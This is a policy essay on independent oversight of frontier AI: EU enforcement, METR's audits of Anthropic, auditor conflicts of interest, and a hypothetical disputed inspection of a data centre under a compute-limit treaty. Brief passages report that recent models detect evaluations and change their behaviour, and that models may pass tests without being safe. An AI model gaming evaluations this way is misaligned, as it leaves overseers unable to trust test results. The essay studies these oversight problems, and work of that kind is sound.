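| Who pays | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations | EU budget, and fees from governments that ask for help |
| What can follow a finding | Public debate | A Commission investigation |

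A developer can answer the Commission's case before being fined, and can then sue in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Suing does not suspend the Commission's order unless a judge agrees, so a developer cannot block a decision simply by appealing, as governments do at the WTO. Member governments cannot veto a particular decision, but they can challenge it in the same courts. The US government has no formal role, although many of the leading developers are American, and it would have to apply any pressure from outside, for example through trade.

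National governments can impose orders with much less procedure. In June 2026, an American export-control directive forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. Tucker and colleagues object that the government imposed and then reversed the suspension by executive discretion, without any statutory process.

The EU's arrangement is the most complete of those now working, but it depends on the Commission's power to close a market of some 450 million people and on courts that member states already obey. A global body would have neither. The Commission has not yet had to defend an order to recall a leading model, so nobody knows how a court would handle one.

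### When an auditor and a company disagree

Outside the EU, a company's contract with its auditor usually determines what happens when they disagree. The best-documented example involves Anthropic and METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals as low. METR reviewed an internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models could not yet do enough damage. They gave little credit to its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

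The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of the public report would assume.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of their conclusions. Anthropic was still free to disagree and METR to complain, but no third party had the job of deciding whether the monitoring was good enough.

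On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of the METR team's risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential facts and used it heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to publish its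 main conclusions, including an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR and Anthropic also differed over an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An audit ought to settle this sort of question, but here the company and its auditor can each keep their own answer.

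Public revision has sometimes narrowed a disagreement. METR (2026) published its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 report and then an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences. This resembles the interim reports of WTO panels, but a panel then issues a ruling, whereas METR can only issue another review.

Outsiders cannot get access either. As chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, Byrne asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment (Byrne 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic declined on 4 December on commercial grounds. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that reasons not to publish the evidence did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. His argument is good, and the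 IAEA's Board receives confidential reports on much the same principle. But those reports often leak, which would worry a company afraid of helping its rivals.

An appeals body might not have been able to settle the dispute. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety, because companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could prove false. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and good scores may only mean that training taught the model to pass the tests. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adds that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's parameters and training logs may not settle the question. Appeal judges would have no standard to apply,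 but they could still rule on narrower questions, such as whether a redaction was justified or whether the auditor saw everything the company had promised to show.

### Experts with a stake in the answer

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people, holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. An accountant would normally have to step aside from an audit after living with or dating the people being audited.

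Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its most uncomfortable findings about Anthropic, and those findings count against the idea that friendship had silenced METR. Gyges's point about numbers holds up better. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the October assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks, or about six months of one person's work, and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's own conditions for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. It is hard to call evaluators fully independent when they work at the company's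 desks, on its hardware and with its models. The UN had the same problem when it borrowed equipment for its inspectors in Iraq. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has also been its business partner since 2025.

Few people understand the most advanced models well, and most of those who do have worked for the handful of companies that build them, many for pay that included shares. Suppose 200 people in the world are qualified to audit a leading developer, and that three rival companies each employ 50 of them or have given them shares. Excluding anyone with ties to the audited company leaves 150 auditors, but 100 of those have a stake in a competitor and might profit from a harsh report. If ties to any of the three companies are disqualifying, only 50 remain. An international body would also lose anyone whose nationality the host government refused, and would have to divide the rest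 among all the sites it inspected.

The problem appeared quickly on the UN panel, even though the panel inspects nothing. Four of its 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The panel allows no more than two members per employer, but it doesn't cap the industry's total, so 20 companies could fill all 40 seats. Morse and colleagues had proposed a main committee with no direct ties to industry or government, and no more than three industry-linked experts in each working group of 15 to 20. The UN panel's share of company employees, one in ten, is below that working-group limit, but they sit on the panel itself.

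Members also receive no pay, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a UN briefing. This saves governments money, but someone who works unpaid for three years needs another income. In AI, that income is most likely to come from a technology company or a university department that may take industry money.

The panel's own funding raises similar questions. Its funders include the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which grew out of a technology fortune. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel has not published the amounts, any conditions attached to them, or its members' declarations of interest, but they add that this is not evidence of capture. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, discloses that it has also received Omidyar money. Four days after the panel's brief on OpenAI, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest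 After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

Governments had also tried to keep the panel separate from the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policies to promote, and asked for support from across the UN system instead. The office's head now coordinates the panel's secretariat, although staff from other UN agencies take part and the UN maintains that the secretariat does not direct the science. Common Dreams reported that a UN agency has also convened an AI commission whose members include technology executives, among them the head of Amazon. That commission is clearly not an independent reviewer, but its existence makes it harder to explain that the panel is separate.

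Other scientific bodies handle declarations of interest differently. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish its declarations and set up a committee that can make members withdraw from a subject. The withdrawal rule is more useful for an inspectorate, which cannot exclude everyone with relevant past ties, but it works only if enough qualified people remain to take over.

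### Three calls in November

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was one of three new proposals for outside checks on AI in November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on the 9th. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company could therefore decide that testing is not appropriate, and the Call apparently gives nobody the power to overrule it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

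On 23 November, Guterres went further and asked for a global framework with independent oversight within a year. Neither he nor the governments that welcomed his request have settled who would appoint the overseers or hear complaints against them.

A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain plans to pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. As announced, it too lacks rules on who would employ the checkers or what a government could do if it rejected their findings. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China, both members, could keep such rules out of the text.

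## A disputed data-centre inspection under four sets of rules

The November proposals do not settle what happens when a government disputes an inspection, and most research on verification leaves out that question. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, divides an international AI agreement into rules, institutions that settle disputes, and technical checks, but assesses only the checks. One way to fill the gap is to follow a hypothetical inspection from the first complaint to the appeal.

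### How AI differs from uranium and tariffs

Trade judges and nuclear inspectors mostly deal with things that last, such as published tariffs and traces of uranium. A training run can be over in days and leaves behind only activity logs, saved copies of the half-trained model, and the finished model. The operator can delete the logs in minutes and copy the model to another country. An order to delete a model would be harder to enforce than an order to lift a tariff, because nobody can be sure that every copy is gone.

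Operators also have honest reasons to delete records. Some AI companies offer customers a service that keeps no data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that operators might store sensitive records for only a few days, because the files may contain medical data or classified intelligence. If a dispute lasted weeks, those records would be deleted before it ended. They estimate that a month's storage adds roughly 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing the data, so operators could keep the records longer at little extra cost.

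Secrecy is a harder problem, because full access would expose the company's model and perhaps military work. Baker and colleagues therefore propose running the tests on a small, jointly guarded group of computers that outputs only a verdict, at the extreme a single "pass" or "fail". That protects the host, but an appeal judge can't review a one-word answer, and a longer one may leak an algorithm.

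Experts also disagree about what tests of a model prove. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without knowing more than the engineers who built them. Rost points out that AI has no equivalent, because testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it lacks one. Treaty drafters can avoid part of this argument by limiting the size of training runs rather than what models can do. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit training runs because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

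### What inspectors could measure

Inspectors at a known site would have to check that the work its owner declares took place and follows the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check this: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but an operator could probably get around the technical ones until engineers have developed them much further.

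*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware methods by readiness and concluded that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Inspectors could use billing records and power meters today. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Power readings alone can't distinguish training from a climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. A tamper-resistant counter inside each chip would be more precise, but chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and wide adoption would take about four more years.

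In compute accounting, the operator lists what its chips did, and inspectors re-run random samples of that work in a facility that both sides trust, which governments would first have to build. Inspectors then work out how many hours of chip time the listed work would have needed, and the operator must explain any hours left over. But a chip may deliver anything from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its peak output, depending on the work and the software, so an honest operator with slow software can look just like a dishonest one with fast software. Scher and Thiergart add that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one large run, so inspectors who looked at only one site might see little that was suspicious.

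### The invented case

State A and State B belong to a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. B has declared a data centre with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and says the centre only runs existing models for customers. A doubts this. Its satellite images show a steady rise in heat from the building, and a former contractor says half the building is now closed to most staff. A asks for an inspection.

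The inspectorate names a team of five, and B refuses two of them. One used to work for a competitor of the company that owns the site. The other is a citizen of A whom B suspects of spying. B also says that the site does work for its armed forces, and invokes national security to keep out the rest of the team.

When inspectors do see the records, they still can't tell whether customer work used all the chips. The listed work would have kept 10,000 chips busy at 40 per cent of peak speed. B says its slow software reached only 20 per cent, so the work needed all 20,000. If the chips did run at 40 per cent, 10,000 were free to train a model. The inspectors report the gap, and B appeals.

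The value of delay to B is easy to calculate. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that the draft treaty uses as its standard, or about 10¹⁵. Ten thousand of them at 40 per cent use perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is about 3.5 × 10²³ a day. Suppose that the run starts at the moment A complains and that all 10,000 chips work on it without a break:

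| Time since the complaint | Operations | Compared with the limit | A procedure that takes this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1.7 × 10²³ | 17 per cent | The chance to block a chemical weapons challenge inspection |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²³ | 35 per cent | Granting access under the draft superintelligence treaty |
| 2.9 days | 10²⁴ | The limit | |
| 5 days | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 times | Explaining a suspicion under the same draft |
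| 24 days | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 times | Settling access under the 2015 Iran deal |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 10 times | Considering one proposed IAEA inspector |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 31 times | An appeal at the WTO or under the MPIA |

At 20 per cent use, the chips would take 5.8 days to reach the limit, and at 90 per cent only 1.3 days. H100s work about twice as fast in a coarser number format, and the draft treaty counts a run by whichever method gives the higher total, so a run in that format would pass the limit in about a day and a half. A would probably not notice the run until some days after it began, so an inspection may come too late to prevent a violation and could only establish whether one took place.

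Inspectors would also have to account for a larger share of the chips' computation in a longer dispute. To rule out a run above the limit over 24 days, they would have to account for 94 per cent of what 20,000 chips can do at 40 per cent use, rising to 98 per cent over 90 days. Baker and colleagues expect significant margins of error from external sensors, so the sensors could not clear B without other evidence.

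### Who could stop the inspection, and when

Supporters of independence would have the inspectorate employ its own staff on long contracts. B could remove an inspector only by showing a judge good reason, and the judge would also review B's security plea. If the judge took three days to remove the competitor's former employee, keep the citizen of A and order B to open the site, a hidden run would pass the limit on the day of the order.

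The appeal would cause a longer delay than the objections. If a report has no effect until an appeal ends, as at the WTO, B gains another 90 days. B might well win, because courts normally expect the accuser to prove its case, and A has shown only that a violation was possible. The process would give B a fair hearing, but if B was guilty, it would also end up with a model about 30 times over the limit.

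With governments in control, B could refuse both inspectors without giving a reason. Under the IAEA's 30-day rule, it could then delay its answer on each proposed replacement long enough to finish a run ten times the limit. Accepting a team would commit B to little, because B alone would judge what its security requires. On the strictest reading of the American position at the WTO, the inspectors would also need B's consent to publish an assessment. B would never have to appeal, since nobody could make a finding against it. A could only complain or stop meeting its own obligations.

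Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the result depends on whether B sits on the Executive Council. If A and B are the Council's two members, B can veto both the inspection and any order to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify.

If A is on the Council and B is not, B has very little protection once the other Council member agrees with A, and it could not appeal. It must open the site within 24 hours, by which time the run would have reached about a third of the limit. In the meantime, officials from another member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site, although B could send a copy of the model out by cable. The inspectors still need B's approval, and the draft has no rule for a host that approves nobody. B could ask for lighter physical access, with more automated checks, on the ground that the site is sensitive.

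A club of willing governments could inspect B quickly if B had joined, because B would have agreed in advance to admit inspectors and to accept arbitrators whose appointment it could not block alone. Its appeal might still take 90 days, and it could leave the club before losing. If B had never joined, it could refuse to admit inspectors. The members could refuse to buy its models or sell it more chips, but the 20,000 it already had would keep working. Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at a few years, so an embargo would weaken B slowly, while the disputed run takes days.

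| Rules | Earliest entry | What B can stop | Result if the records stay unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent staff and judges | Day 3 | Nothing outright, but its appeal suspends the report for 90 days | B probably wins |
| Control by member governments | Day 30, if B agrees | Entry, and on a strict reading the report | No finding |
| Guaranteed role, B on the Council | Never | The inspection and the order to switch off chips | The chips stay on |
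| Guaranteed role, B off the Council | Day 1 | Inspectors it does not approve | The chips go off |
| Club, B a member | Day 1, if the club copies the draft's deadline | Nothing outright, but it can appeal or resign | Depends on who must prove the case |
| Club, B outside | Never | Everything on its own territory | Members can refuse trade |

Inspectors would often end up with unclear records, so a treaty has to settle who must prove what. B can keep running its chips if the accuser must prove a violation, but has to switch them off if the host must account for their use. A good argument for putting the burden on the host is that it knows what its chips did and controls the evidence. However, that rule would sometimes penalise an honest operator with slow software.

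### Six clauses and how governments could abuse them

A treaty could require the operator to seal its evidence as soon as another member complains, without waiting for a vote. The operator would lock its logs, software and saved models in a store on its own premises that neither side could open alone. It would also give the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Nobody would read the contents until a judge allowed it, so sealing would reveal no secrets.

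*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that could help. It would sit on the link between a data centre and the outside world and record the traffic for later checking by a method that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to check the declared work against the recording, and the device would not reveal chips that B had never declared. Ansari argues that such equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering can be detected, which is the IAEA's standard.

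B could get around the seal by deleting files before a complaint arrived. The treaty would therefore have to require operators to keep records for perhaps 90 days, whether or not anyone had complained, and treat missing records as a breach in themselves. A could abuse the clause by complaining every month, but the harm would be small because sealing copies would not interrupt B's work.

Sealing does not stop the chips from running, so a 90-day appeal leaves time for a very large training run. Scher and Thiergart describe a limit that might prevent this. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and slow the connections between the groups. Each group could still answer customers' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. A single group at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 226 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. Better methods of training over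 slow connections would weaken the limit.

A might use such limits to hold back a competitor. Switching off 10,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $43 million at the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100. The treaty could make the accuser deposit that sum, but a rich state might be willing to spend it to slow a rival laboratory for three months. A safer rule would start the limit only when the inspectors themselves report unexplained chips, and end it after two weeks unless a judge renews it.

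Pre-approved pools would settle most objections to individual inspectors before a dispute began. Each member would approve a list of inspectors every year and could not object to anyone on it once an inspection had started, much as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. B could have struck out the competitor's former employee months earlier. The treaty would still need to set a minimum number of specialists for each list.

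That minimum could not be high. Two academics whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that there are 100 to 200 hardware security researchers in the United States, including graduate students, and at least 200 in Europe. A pool also gives every government's intelligence service a list of people to bribe or threaten. Drawing each team by lot at the last minute would make it harder to reach the people chosen.

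The treaty could let B refuse an inspector for cause if new facts emerge after approval, such as a job offer from a competitor. B would present its evidence to a duty judge, in a closed hearing if necessary, and the judge would have 12 hours to decide. A substitute with the same skills, also drawn by lot, would already be travelling, and the rest of the team would start work in the meantime, so neither objection would delay the inspection. The treaty could also allow B one refusal without reasons, for a suspicion it could not safely prove. A could not use the procedure to bring in someone friendlier, because it would not choose the substitute.

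B's security plea should be handled separately. As in the draft by Scher and colleagues, it could change how inspectors check a building without ending the check. Any host would be tempted to call the whole building military, but less so if it had to switch off any chips the instruments could not account for.

Letting appeal judges stay until they are replaced would prevent a government from emptying the court, as the United States did at the WTO. But a government that liked the current judges could then keep them for years by blocking their successors. The treaty could allow a judge one extra year at most and then fill the seat by lot from a reserve list that members had approved earlier. It should also pay judges a salary instead of daily fees.

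Suppose three of the five inspectors accept B's explanation and two do not. Publishing the dissent would make leaks like those over Douma less likely, but both sides would try to exploit it. If one dissenter were the citizen of A, B would say that A had ordered the dissent, and A would quote it as though it were the official report. The treaty could require dissenters to identify the measurement or calculation they reject, and require the majority to answer each point. That would make it harder to write a dissent on a government's instructions. The same officials should remove secrets from both the report and the dissent, or B could use secrecy to censor the one it disliked.

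Separating findings of fact from findings of breach, much as the IAEA does, would probably help most. The inspectors would report how many chips they could not account for and the assumptions behind that number, and judges or a board of governments would then decide whether there was a breach. B could challenge a fact only by pointing to an error in the measurement, and could argue about security and proof only after the facts were public.

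Here the inspectors might even settle the case on the facts, by taking B's software from the sealed store and running it. If it reached only 20 per cent of peak speed, B's account would hold. But B might have slowed the software on purpose, so Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a high but achievable efficiency and helping honest operators to reach it, perhaps with compensation.

A calculation can contain a judgment, as zeroing did in the WTO's dumping disputes. If inspectors assume 40 per cent use, B has 10,000 unexplained chips, and if they assume 20 per cent, it has none, so whoever chooses the assumption largely decides the case. Members would have to fix the efficiency figures and the counting rule for number formats before any dispute arose, and revise them as chips and software improved. A great power that could block those revisions could get the outcomes it wanted in later cases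 without being a party to them.

### The case with the clauses in force

A complains at noon on a Monday, and the operator seals its records at once. The inspectors enter at midnight, when the run would have reached 17 per cent of the limit. A substitute has replaced the competitor's former employee on the team. By Wednesday noon, with the run at 69 per cent, the inspectors have found the gap in the records and slowed the connections. They spend the next week testing B's software.

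If the software proves slow, B gets its connections back and a published report clears it. If it proves fast, the inspectors report 10,000 unexplained chips, and the judges consider the breach while the limit stays in place. They would have to decide the appeal in less than the full 90 days, because a single group of 128 chips that continued training the half-trained model would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 70 more days.

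All of this assumes the run began with the complaint. If it began three days earlier, B already has the model. B could also lock the gate on Monday night, but the other members would know within hours and could treat all 20,000 chips as unexplained.
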